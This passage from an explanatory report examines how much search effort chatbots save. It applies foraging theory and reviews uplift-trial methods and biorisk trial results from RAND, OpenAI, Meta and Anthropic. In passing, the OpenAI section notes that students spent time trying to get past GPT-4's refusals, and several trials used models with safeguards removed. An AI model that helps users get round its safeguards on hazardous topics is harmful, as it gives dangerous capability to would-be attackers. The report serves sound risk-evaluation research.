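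The warnings worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among those who saw highlighting and began with a complete question, 15 of 31 asked a meaningful follow-up on the third pair, where the answer was wrong, compared with 5 of 24 on the second pair, where it was right. The researchers had set up the tool to use the correct measurements when answering follow-up questions on the third pair. Outside the laboratory, asking the same chatbot again may produce the same mistake.

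### When checking costs more than the search saved

Someone who reads five web pages does some checking along the way, because they notice when the pages disagree. A chatbot user has to check the answer separately, and the time this takes depends heavily on what they already know.

In the lemon tree example, the web search takes 60 minutes and the chatbot search takes 10 minutes before any checking. Suppose the chatbot's answer contains ten claims and each takes v minutes to check. The time saved is then

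60 − (10 + 10v) = 50 − 10v

The chatbot saves no time overall if each check takes five minutes. An experienced gardener who can check a claim in one minute saves 40 minutes overall. A beginner, who has to find a source and learn its vocabulary first, might need seven minutes per claim and would spend 20 minutes more than if they had searched the web.

Most beginners won't check all ten claims, and many will check none. Those who check none save the full 50 minutes, but they may lose more time than that to mistakes. If skipping the checks makes a wrong diagnosis ten percentage points more likely, and a wrong diagnosis wastes ten hours of work, the expected loss is an hour.

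The same reasoning applies to the first car experiment. Over all five tasks, people using the model saved about nine minutes each and made about half a mistake more, on average. The trade is worthwhile only if a wrong choice wastes less than about 20 minutes, and choosing the wrong vehicle for a business would waste far more. But the researchers deliberately included a task that the model would get wrong, so errors were probably more common than in everyday use.

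Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied who checks a chatbot's answers and whether checking helps in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as forests and plant diversity. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of each participant's six suggestions were meant to be wrong. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

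Whether people checked the chatbot's answers elsewhere depended mainly on the person. 82 people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, and whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. This would be an inefficient way to search, since checking is more useful when the answer is doubtful.

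People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites did not tend to give better answers. One likely reason is that the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so someone who checked could easily find a page that repeated the mistake. Checking the web would probably help more on questions with less confusing sources.

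People who generally consulted other AI tools were more accurate. But they did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so their accuracy may reflect the kind of people they were rather than the tools. When the chatbot's suggestion was wrong, participants who knew more about chatbots did better, whereas those who felt familiar with the subject did worse. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot often rejected correct answers.

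Web access may not fully undo the harm of a bad suggestion. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions with AI help and could also consult other sources. Searching the web made them more accurate, but overall they still did worse than people who had no AI.

### Leaving too early or too late

The marginal value theorem gives a rule for when to leave a patch, but applying it to a chatbot requires deciding what counts as a patch. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* treats each reply as one, and on that view the user should move on quickly because the next patch is only seconds away. If the whole conversation is one patch, the user leaves it only by opening another source or ending the search. Treating the conversation as the patch seems to explain mistakes better, because a new reply from the same model often repeats the errors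 of the last one.

A user may stop searching too early because the answer looks complete. People gather information from web pages gradually, but a chatbot's answer arrives all at once, and then there seems to be nothing more to learn from it. Stopping there is efficient if the answer is right, but a user with a wrong answer has no reason to look for another source, even though one would be very valuable. This would explain why so many people in the car experiment asked only one question.

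Other studies also find that people stop searching early with chatbots. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) describes research in which 21 expert users looked at far fewer sources with a chatbot-like answer engine than with a search engine. Iannelli and Ai found that 34% of chatbot sessions involved no other web activity, compared with 19.5% of the same people's search sessions. Some of these users had probably found what they needed, and people may ask chatbots different kinds of questions.

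In Allu and Kagan's experiment, 63% of chatbot users chose one of the first ten events they saw, compared with 49% of menu users. Allu and Kagan suspect "prompting fatigue", in which the effort of writing messages leaves people with less patience for examining the results. They acknowledge that some people may have stopped because nothing further down the list looked better.

A user may also stay with a chatbot too long, because it almost always replies. A web searcher eventually reaches the end of a page or sees that the results have become irrelevant, but a chatbot with nothing useful to add can still produce several more paragraphs and offer to continue. People already tend to stay too long when the gains are visibly running out, as Wilke and colleagues found with their word puzzles.

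Some of Allu and Kagan's participants kept prompting for a long time, which helps explain why the chatbot group was slower on average. Chatbot users also made about twice as many requests as menu users for things the catalogue didn't contain (1.17 against 0.60). *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026), a study of people searching together, found that direct answers from a model led to repeated requests for information and that sessions with an AI agent lasted longer than sessions with Google. The participants may have been learning more or discussing the answers, so the longer sessions weren't necessarily wasteful.

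### Agents that decide when to move on

Newer systems, called research agents, search the web themselves, so the software also decides which sources to open and when to leave them. Some developers have taken rules for these decisions from foraging theory. *Scent of Knowledge* (2025) uses information scent to train models that search while they reason. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) describes a browsing agent that chooses between searching and browsing by weighing the chance of success against the time required, and records dead ends to avoid revisiting them.

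*PatchScout* (West and Dragut, 2026) deals most directly with patch-leaving. Its agent collects web pages on a theme, such as universities that run autism support programmes. The agent treats each search's results and the pages a few links away as a patch. If a search returns ten results and every page has eight links, going three links deep could mean reading about 5,850 pages, so the agent needs a rule for when to stop.

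One of the rules they tested compares the share of relevant pages found so far in a patch with the average from earlier patches, and starts a new search when it falls below that average. Another uses the predicted value of the best links the agent has not yet opened. Both rules are close to the marginal value theorem. On four topics, PatchScout found more relevant pages, on a wider range of websites, than conventional crawlers and other research agents. It also found 102 entities missing from an existing research collection.

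West and Dragut point out that most research agents stop once they have enough material for an answer, even if they have missed a lot. The user may not realise how much is missing. Agents can also search for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents often recognised that their search results were useless but rarely stopped searching as a result. When the researchers told the agents how many steps they had, the agents tended to stop when the steps ran out, whatever evidence they had found.

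## What is the chatbot compared with, and how is the saving measured?

To measure how much search effort a chatbot saves, researchers have to choose a baseline. They also have to choose what to count, because they can't observe effort directly.

Suppose a beginner wants to tune an old piano and takes five hours to find, read and check the information with the newest chatbot. These invented figures show how the saving changes with the baseline.

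| Baseline | Search cost (hours) | Hours saved by the new chatbot | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 30 | 25 | How far search cost has fallen since the age of print |
| Web without AI | 12 | 7 | What chatbots add to the older web |
| Web with AI summaries | 9 | 4 | What a chatbot adds to the tools most people now use |
| Previous chatbot | 6 | 1 | What this release adds |
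| Human tutor | 3 | −2 | Whether a chatbot can replace a teacher |

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. ("RCT" stands for randomised controlled trial.) The interviewees described very different comparison groups. Some studies allowed only basic internet search or tools without AI, while others provided human experts or alternative software. People add chatbots to tools they already use, so an uplift figure is easy to misread unless the study states what the comparison group had.

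### Libraries and the open literature

Chatbot trials don't normally use a library baseline, but an exercise from the 1960s gives some idea of what skilled people could do with open publications alone. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might be next to acquire nuclear weapons. The laboratory asked three young physicists, who had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons, to design a nuclear explosive using only unclassified sources.

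The work took about three person-years over two and a half calendar years, and ended in 1967 without anyone building the device. Officials concluded that the design was credible, according to a summary report that the government later released with heavy deletions.

The experiment shows that open sources were enough for three trained physicists who spent years on the work. This is weaker than the claim people sometimes cite it to prove, that secrecy is useless because everything is in the library. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't provide a figure for uplift. The three person-years also include calculation and design, so the time spent searching is an unknown part of the total.

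### The web, with and without AI

Chatbots are usually compared with the web without AI tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that the AI developer Anthropic described its version of this baseline as "2023 level online resources". Zhang and colleagues had their control participants use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary.

This baseline gives a clean comparison, but it is becoming artificial now that search engines include AI and return some AI-written pages. If the control group can read the AI summaries, the trial measures how much a separate chatbot adds to ordinary searching as it now is. The uplift will probably be smaller, even though the chatbot is just as helpful, because the control group gets some of the same help. Two trials of the same chatbot could therefore correctly report quite different savings, depending on whether their control groups can use AI summaries.

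### Human tutors

A tutor is the hardest baseline for a chatbot to beat, because a good tutor can watch the learner work and correct mistakes. The piano's owner needs two hours more with the chatbot than with a tutor, so a trial comparing a chatbot group with a tutor group would show no benefit from the chatbot.

That result could still be worrying if the subject were dangerous. Few qualified people would knowingly teach someone to build a weapon, and anyone asked might report the request. A chatbot somewhat worse than a tutor could be a large improvement for a person who can't get a tutor.

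Zhang and colleagues compared novices' scores with those of experts, who could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues. This tests whether a chatbot can make up for missing training, not whether it can teach.

### Models already released

A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know what it adds to the models people already have. The developer could test this with human participants, but it is much cheaper to give the new model and an existing one the same questions and compare their scores. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, OpenAI has used "uplift" for this kind of difference between model versions. The scores measure only the models, and people may not be able to use all of the added capability.

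### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to make these comparisons explicit. The paper covers open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. It defines marginal risk as the additional risk these models pose to society compared with closed models, older technologies such as web search, or another relevant reference point. Several of the same researchers had already recommended such comparisons in a policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises.

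The framework has six steps. Applied to a harmless worry, that open models will help pupils cheat on their homework, they are:

1. Identify the threat: which pupils would cheat, on what work, and how.
2. Establish the existing risk: how many pupils already copy from friends or websites.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as supervised exams.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk: how much more cheating happens with open models than without them.
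5. Consider how easily schools could defend against the increase, perhaps by asking pupils to explain their work aloud.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how good the models will be next year.

Uplift studies contribute mainly to the fourth step. A small uplift may add more risk where there are no defences than a large one would where defences are good.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier analyses of misuse, on subjects from scams to biosecurity, and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that the six did not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, not that the analyses were wrong. In biosecurity, for example, researchers had shown that models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was on the internet.

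Marginal risk can also be high under this framework. Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had tools for this, but added considerable risk for fake intimate images of real people. Image-editing software had made such images possible for decades, but open models made them much easier to produce for people without editing skills. The added risk came largely because less effort was needed, which is also the main concern about chatbots and hazardous knowledge.

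Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits. It also misses dangers that nobody has thought of, and it leaves open the choice of reference point, which matters a great deal when models improve every few months.

### When the baseline keeps moving

Suppose 5% of beginners manage to tune a piano using the web alone, and each new chatbot raises the success rate by a fifth compared with the one before. The first raises it to 6%, the second to 7.2%, and the sixth to about 15%, triple the original rate. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor will see six small increases, the largest about 2.5 percentage points. If its policy is to hold back any model that raises success by half or more, it will release all six.

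An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. The obvious remedy is to compare every model with the same baseline, such as the web without AI.

The objection to a fixed baseline is that it ignores the tools people already have. If the developer withholds the sixth chatbot, beginners will use the fifth, and about 12.4% of them will succeed. Withholding the sixth therefore prevents a rise of 2.5 percentage points, whereas a comparison with the web alone would suggest ten. Paskov and colleagues also warn that outdated baselines may no longer be realistic as open models improve and AI becomes part of everyday tools.

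This reply is more convincing when the earlier models are open than when they are closed, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a developer could also restrict its earlier closed models. The reply is also a problem when there are several developers, because each can correctly say that its own release adds little to what the others' models provide, even if the releases together add a lot.

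Both comparisons are useful. A fixed baseline shows how much easier the task has become, and a moving one shows what a particular decision would change. A trial can include both by having three groups, one with the web, one with an older model and one with the new model. One of the researchers on the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues writes, in an essay published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. The trial cost $1.9 million. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year, because a rigorous trial takes too long to fit between the end of a model's training and its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial by Hong and colleagues was running.

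Even with a fixed baseline, results from different years are hard to compare because people get better at using chatbots. A trial's result reflects both the model's abilities and its users' skill with it. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete beginners with AI might show little uplift at first but do much better after six months of learning to use it. Another interviewee distinguished between how well people use AI for a task today and how well they would use the same model after a few years of practice. A trial run today measures current use, although safety decisions often depend on how well people would use the model with practice.

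### What researchers can count

The main measures each correspond roughly to a quantity in foraging theory, although the matches are an interpretation.

| Measure | Closest foraging quantity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test or written plan | Total gain (G) | Leaves out time |
| Completion | Whether G was enough for the task | Treats a near miss as a total failure |
| Time to completion | Total time (TB + TW) | Includes time spent on the task itself |
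| Queries and sources used | Number of patches visited | Ignores how useful each source was |
| Steps reached | Progress towards the gain needed | Some steps are much harder than others |
| Self-reported effort | Mental cost of searching | People judge effort differently |

Scores are more informative when researchers also test the model by itself. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores, with confidence intervals, for people alone, the model alone and the two together. If the model does better alone than with a person, the person is failing to ask for what it can provide or rejecting good answers, and the combined score understates what the model can provide.

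Zhang and colleagues also asked participants for their best answer at regular intervals. These answers approximate the gain curve in the marginal value theorem by showing when extra time stops improving the answer. They can miss some gains, since a person may learn a great deal before their answer changes.

Hong and colleagues used nearly all the measures in the table. They set a standard for success and a lower "milestone" standard for each task, and later divided four of the five tasks into a total of 22 steps to see where people stopped. They logged searches, messages to the models and the time spent in each window. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. The models may still have saved effort, because people who attend for four hours a day may work equally hard with either set of tools and get further with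 one of them.

Counting queries can mislead for a similar reason. If people with a chatbot open half as many web pages, they may be finding what they need faster or no longer checking what they find.

No published trial on hazardous knowledge has separated the time people spend finding sources from the time they spend reading them. Nor has any isolated the rate of gain, the accuracy of information scent, the time spent checking, or how close people come to leaving a source at the best moment. So no trial measures, in hours, the marginal search effort a chatbot saves. Logs of window time could provide part of that measurement, but they can't show whether someone looking at a page is learning anything.

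One task in the study by Zhang and colleagues came close to isolating the effort of finding a source, though not by design. Both groups received the key published paper, so most of the searching was already done. They scored about the same on this task, whereas the group with models did better on the other seven sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper turned a search task into a reading task and left less room for uplift. That would fit the idea that chatbots help a lot with finding sources, but the result is inconclusive because the participants' instructions left something out and models refused to answer.

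### When most people never finish

Time to completion is hard to interpret when many people don't complete the task, although it looks like the most direct measure of search effort. Suppose ten beginners try to tune a piano using the web, and ten others use the web and a chatbot. Everyone has 20 hours. In the web group, two people finish, after 6 and 8 hours. In the chatbot group, six finish, after 4, 6, 14, 16, 17 and 18 hours.

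The two fastest people finished sooner with the chatbot, and four more finished who might otherwise have failed. Yet the average time among those who finished is 7 hours with the web and 12.5 hours with the chatbot, which makes the chatbot appear to slow people down. Those four were slow, which raised the chatbot group's average. The web group's slowest people never finished, so their times aren't included in its average.

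Statisticians call the unfinished times "censored" because we know only that they are longer than 20 hours. The median doesn't solve the problem either, because fewer than half of the web group finished, so that group has no median finishing time.

One solution is to compare each group's average time to finish, counting anyone who didn't finish within the limit as 20 hours. This average is called the restricted mean survival time, a name that comes from medical studies of how long patients live. The web group's average is (6 + 8 + 8 × 20)/10, or 17.4 hours. The chatbot group's is (75 + 4 × 20)/10, or 15.5 hours, where 75 is the total for the six who finished. The chatbot saved an average of 1.9 hours within the 20-hour limit.

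People who drop out early must be handled differently, because nobody knows whether they would have finished by hour 20. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts them until they leave. If one of ten people finishes in hour 4, 90% have not finished. If two people then drop out in hour 5 and one of the remaining seven finishes in hour 8, the estimated share who have not finished falls to six sevenths of 90%, or about 77%. The estimated success rate by hour 8 is therefore about 23%, although only two of the ten people have finished.

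The method assumes that people who left early would have done as well as those who stayed, which is doubtful if they left because they were stuck. Hong and colleagues used this method for their time estimates but counted people who left early as failures in their main analysis, so the two sets of results measure slightly different things.

On one of Hong and colleagues' tasks, the restricted mean time was about six days shorter for the group with models (p = 0.02). Time did not differ significantly on the other tasks or on the main outcome. About 94% of participants never completed the main outcome, so nearly everyone in both groups counts as having taken the full time, and even a large saving for the few who succeeded would hardly change the average. Because participants could work on several tasks at once, Hong and colleagues treat these times as a sign of overall efficiency, not as the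 speed of any one task.

### How a time limit changes the result

A trial's deadline can make a saving in time show up as a difference in success, or hide it. Suppose everyone needs 12 hours to learn to tune a piano with the web and eight with a chatbot, a saving of four hours. If the trial stops after ten hours, only the chatbot group succeeds. If it stops after 15, everyone in both groups succeeds and there appears to be no uplift.

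The right time limit depends on whether the research concerns people who would soon give up or people with months to spare. Limits in published studies vary widely. Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in total, and told participants not to study at home. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The experts in Zhang's study had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have scored higher with more time, so comparing them with novices may understate what experts can do.

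Developers' reports often leave out how much time participants had for the task. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that it was often hard to tell whether participants had a day or a week.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Power depends on the number of participants, the size of the effect and how common success is. In the piano example, a trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%, and more than 8,000 in each group for a rise from 5% to 6%. Comparing each model only with the last is therefore also a practical problem, because a trial of affordable size would miss nearly every increase from one model to the next.

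Hong and colleagues calculated that 75 people per group would give the trial 90% power. Based on pilot work, they expected about 19% of the web group and 40% of the group with models to complete the main sequence of tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% for the web group and 27% for the group with models. The actual rates were about 7% for the web group and 5% for the group with models. At the web group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

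Success rates were low partly because the main outcome required passing three tasks, so a person who passed two counted the same as one who passed none. Measures of partial progress use more of the data from a trial and so have more statistical power, but someone who completes three quarters of a dangerous project may still pose no danger.

Other laboratory trials have been far smaller. Gupta and colleagues list one with eight participants and another with ten, split into two groups of five. If four out of five people succeeded with a chatbot and one out of five without it, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time.

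*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers who have no better estimate to plan for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between people). A trial then needs roughly 170 to 300 people per group to meet the paper's strict false-positive limit of 1 in 200 with the usual 80% power (the chance of detecting a real effect of that size). Testing whether a chatbot helps novices more than experts takes about four times as many people as testing whether it helps at all.

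Researchers can also learn from observing how participants work, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* proposes. Observing ten people closely could reveal where a chatbot saves time, which a success rate can't, but it would be a poor guide to how often it does. Larger studies are still better, because they are more likely to capture the important ways people and models interact.

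### Grading written work

An electronic tuner can show whether a piano is in tune, but somebody has to judge a written plan. Graders usually follow a rubric, a list of features that earn points. Even so, they may disagree, become harsher or more lenient over time, or favour the group they expect to do better.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using graders who have no other role in the study and don't know which group produced each answer. It also recommends shuffling the answers, practising on shared examples and reporting how closely graders agree. One measure of agreement estimates, from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. The guidelines suggest a minimum of 0.7. At that level, a trial needs about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as many participants as it would with perfect grading.

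It is hard to keep graders from guessing who used a chatbot. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, answers written with models were about 38 words longer on average and had more step-by-step lists. A grader might recognise that style or be impressed by it, and would then score the plan higher although it was no better. This risk is greater when the rubric rewards detail.

### When AI reaches the control group

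Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination, in which people in the control group use AI themselves, from spillover, in which they pick up its advice from others, for instance in a shared classroom.

Both usually make uplift look smaller. Suppose a chatbot raises success by 12 percentage points, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses one and gets the same benefit. The control group's success rate rises by three points, so the measured difference is only nine.

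If the researchers know how many people broke the rules, they can correct for it. The two groups differed in chatbot use by 75 percentage points instead of 100, so the corrected figure is 9/0.75, or 12. This correction assumes that AI helped the rule-breakers as much as it helped the others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends it only as a secondary analysis. The main analysis should compare people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they used. Removing the rule-breakers could bias the comparison, just as dropping people who left early could.

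The interviewees suggested precautions such as restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups and an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Zhang and colleagues recorded every use of the models on their own platform, but they couldn't rule out use elsewhere. They thought cheating was unlikely because most of the people doing the written tasks were staff on hourly pay, with no bonus for good answers.

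Under that arrangement, though, people with no stake in the result may also search less hard than someone who badly wants the information. Paying them for success would make their motivation more realistic, but it would also give the control group a reason to cheat.

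## What have trials based on written plans found?

In most trials that AI developers have run, participants write an answer or a plan and experts score it. The first two such trials to appear, both on models from 2023, found no statistically significant benefit from a chatbot. In trials that Anthropic reported in 2025, novices with a model scored about 1.7 to 2.5 times as high as novices with the web alone, but every plan still contained a mistake serious enough to make it fail.

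### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise that RAND ran in 2023. Twelve teams of three played hostile groups, and each wrote a plan for one of four scenarios. In every scenario, one team had only the web, and the other two each had the web and one of two chatbots, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B. Both chatbots dated from summer 2023, and newer models have since surpassed them.

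Each team had seven weeks to work on its plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it, for a team total of up to 240. RAND aimed to give each team a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to working with language models. The teams could not use printed books or sources in other languages, so even the web-only teams had less to search than a real group would.

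Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan received one score for its biology and one for its operations, and its overall score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). This method gives uneven plans a lower score than an ordinary average would, because a plan with one weak half is likely to fail. For example, a plan scoring 4 and 9 would get 6 overall instead of 6.5.

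| Scenario | Web only | Web and LLM A | Web and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower than web-only teams (p = 0.64). Teams using LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than web-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams using LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). The specialists rated none of the plans satisfactory.

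The exercise had too few teams to detect a difference smaller than about one point. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 points would have improved the average web-only score by more than a fifth. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than which tools it had, since scores among the web-only teams alone ranged from 2.99 to 4.32.

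Walsh (2024) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND announced the result as showing that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. The data do not support a claim that strong. In the report itself, RAND is more careful in places and acknowledges that its results could not disprove that a risk exists.

RAND ran three extra teams with unusual backgrounds, all with a chatbot. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, which put them among the three lowest of the fifteen teams. No team that knew as little about these subjects worked without a chatbot, so it is impossible to tell whether the chatbots helped.

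The other extra team knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations. Their plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. However, only four specialists scored it, and they did not hold the round of discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. After reviewing the chat logs and talking to the team, the researchers attributed the result mainly to careful reading of published work and not to the chatbot.

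### Refusals and time in the RAND exercise

Nobody timed the RAND teams' searches, but their remarks afterwards give some idea of how they spent their time. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the web. One team using it said it saved time but offered nothing that wasn't already in the literature. Another found it hard to use even as a research assistant and went back to Google.

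When a chatbot refuses, the user has spent time wording a question, gained nothing and still has to find a source. This may be why LLM A's teams scored so close to the web-only teams. They did worse on the biology (3.63 against 4.13), where they complained most about refusals, and better on the operations (3.94 against 3.06). But neither difference was statistically significant, and the chat logs contain no evidence that the better operational ideas came from the model.

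LLM B answered more readily, but in small pieces and sometimes only after several attempts. One team using it said that the longer they used it, the more they had to check. Another suspected that it had slowed them down and that the time spent checking might cancel out any benefit. A third was pleased with LLM B and said it had provided the information they needed, but received the lowest score of the main twelve teams.

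These remarks come from only eight teams, but they fit the car experiment, in which people misled by a chatbot rarely noticed.

The refusals also limit what the exercise can show about the models. RAND tested chatbots with their safeguards on. This was a reasonable way to find out what the public could have got from them at the time, but a much weaker test of what the same models could have provided without safeguards.

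### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI tested 100 people individually, in sessions of up to five hours. Fifty were experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. The students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended. Half of each group could use only the web, and the other half could also use GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now several generations old.

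Each participant did five written planning tasks. Graders who didn't know which answers involved the model scored each one from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and asked them to rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Experts with GPT-4 | Students with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points higher | 0.25 points higher |
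| Completeness | 0.82 points higher | 0.41 points higher |
| Innovation | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time taken | No evidence of a saving | No evidence of a saving |
| Rated difficulty | No significant difference | No significant difference |

After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of these differences was statistically significant. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and OpenAI noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get past refusals. The model the experts used, as well as their training, may therefore have contributed to their larger gains.

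The results for time and difficulty bear most directly on search effort, and they show no sign that the model reduced it. With or without the model, participants took about 20 to 30 minutes per task and found the tasks about equally hard. Only two of the 100 participants ran out of time, and the median participant finished in a little over three hours, so the five-hour limit can't explain this result.

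But participants with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages per question, so the model did replace some of their browsing. Their times may not have changed because wording questions, reading replies and checking them took about as long as the browsing they replaced. Or people may have found information faster and used the saved time to write a slightly better answer. Foraging theory allows for this, since it doesn't always predict that people will spend less time on a richer source. Participants may also have had a rough idea of how much work each task deserved and stopped when they had done it.

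OpenAI's published results can't separate these explanations. OpenAI didn't record how long participants spent finding, reading and writing, and it let them use the model as much or as little as they liked. Some participants with access to GPT-4 never used it, and others opened no websites. An average across all of them could hide a large saving for some and a loss for others.

OpenAI also found that searching the web was less of an obstacle than it had expected. If so, GPT-4 had less search effort to save. The model had no browsing or data analysis tools, so unlike many current systems, it could not search on a participant's behalf.

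### Was the result really inconclusive?

OpenAI summarised its finding as "at most a mild uplift" that was too small to be conclusive. Whether that summary is fair depends largely on how OpenAI handled multiple comparisons.

Suppose a gardener tests a fertiliser on ten kinds of vegetable and accepts any improvement that chance would produce less than once in 20 times, the usual cut-off of 0.05. Even if the fertiliser does nothing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one vegetable will appear to benefit. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the cut-off by the number of tests, so with ten tests it becomes 0.005.

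The correction makes false alarms rarer but real effects easier to miss. If the fertiliser makes all ten vegetables grow slightly better, each result might fail the stricter test even though the total harvest has clearly increased.

Something like this may have happened in OpenAI's trial. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4 on almost every task, for both experts and students, but OpenAI compared the groups separately for each measure, task and type of participant, then applied the Bonferroni correction. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had looked only at total accuracy and made no correction.

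There is a good case for using the total, because whether people with GPT-4 give more accurate answers is a single natural question, and splitting it would leave parts too small to test well. But accuracy was only one of five measures, and picking the best-looking measure afterwards amounts to running several tests. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and make significance easier to reach.

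OpenAI itself argued against relying too heavily on statistical significance. Standard methods mainly guard against reporting an effect that doesn't exist. OpenAI wanted its trial to give early warning that a model might be dangerous, and for that purpose missing a real danger can do more harm than a false alarm. It also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, a level it considered more worrying. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not statistically significant.

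The evidence seems inconclusive, which does not mean there was no effect. The data suggest that experts with an unrestricted GPT-4 probably did somewhat better. The claim that they did at most slightly better is harder to defend, because OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects, so it could not rule out a moderate one.

OpenAI and RAND reached different conclusions, but their results may not differ much. Both trials were too small to distinguish a modest uplift from none, and the two organisations described that uncertainty differently. OpenAI suggested several other reasons for the different conclusions, including that its trial used a version of GPT-4 without refusals, had more participants and tested individuals instead of teams.

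### Meta's trials of Llama 3

Meta also reported two trials in its 2024 technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. In one, pairs of people with little or moderate training had six hours to write a plan, using either the web alone or the web and Llama 3. Meta had loaded the system with hundreds of relevant scientific papers, which should have made searching easier still. Meta found no significant uplift.

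The other trial, on cybersecurity, measured how many stages of a hacking exercise people completed. The participants were 62 Meta volunteers, half novices and half experts. They did one exercise with only the web, then another of similar difficulty with the web and the largest Llama 3 model. Neither novices nor experts did significantly better with the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice on the first exercise could have helped them on the second, and tiredness or a slightly harder second exercise could have hidden a benefit from the model.

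### Anthropic's trials with novices

Clearer differences appeared in 2025 in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that describe a new model and the tests Anthropic ran on it. In the trial for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, participants had 12 hours over two days to write a detailed plan. Some had basic internet resources, and others also had the model with its safeguards removed. The participants included Anthropic employees and people from outside the company, and the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans using a rubric.

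A few months later, Anthropic reported a similar trial of Claude Sonnet 4 and the more capable Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to do the work. Anthropic calls the participants novices in the system card. In these tests, Anthropic is worried about people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

| Model and participants | Web only | Web and model | Ratio |
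|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% | 50% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |

The improvements are much larger, relative to the baseline, than those in the 2024 trials. But every plan in these trials had critical failures, mistakes that would have stopped it from working. Even the plan from an Anthropic employee who scored 91% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had them. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), plans by people using the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group's plans.

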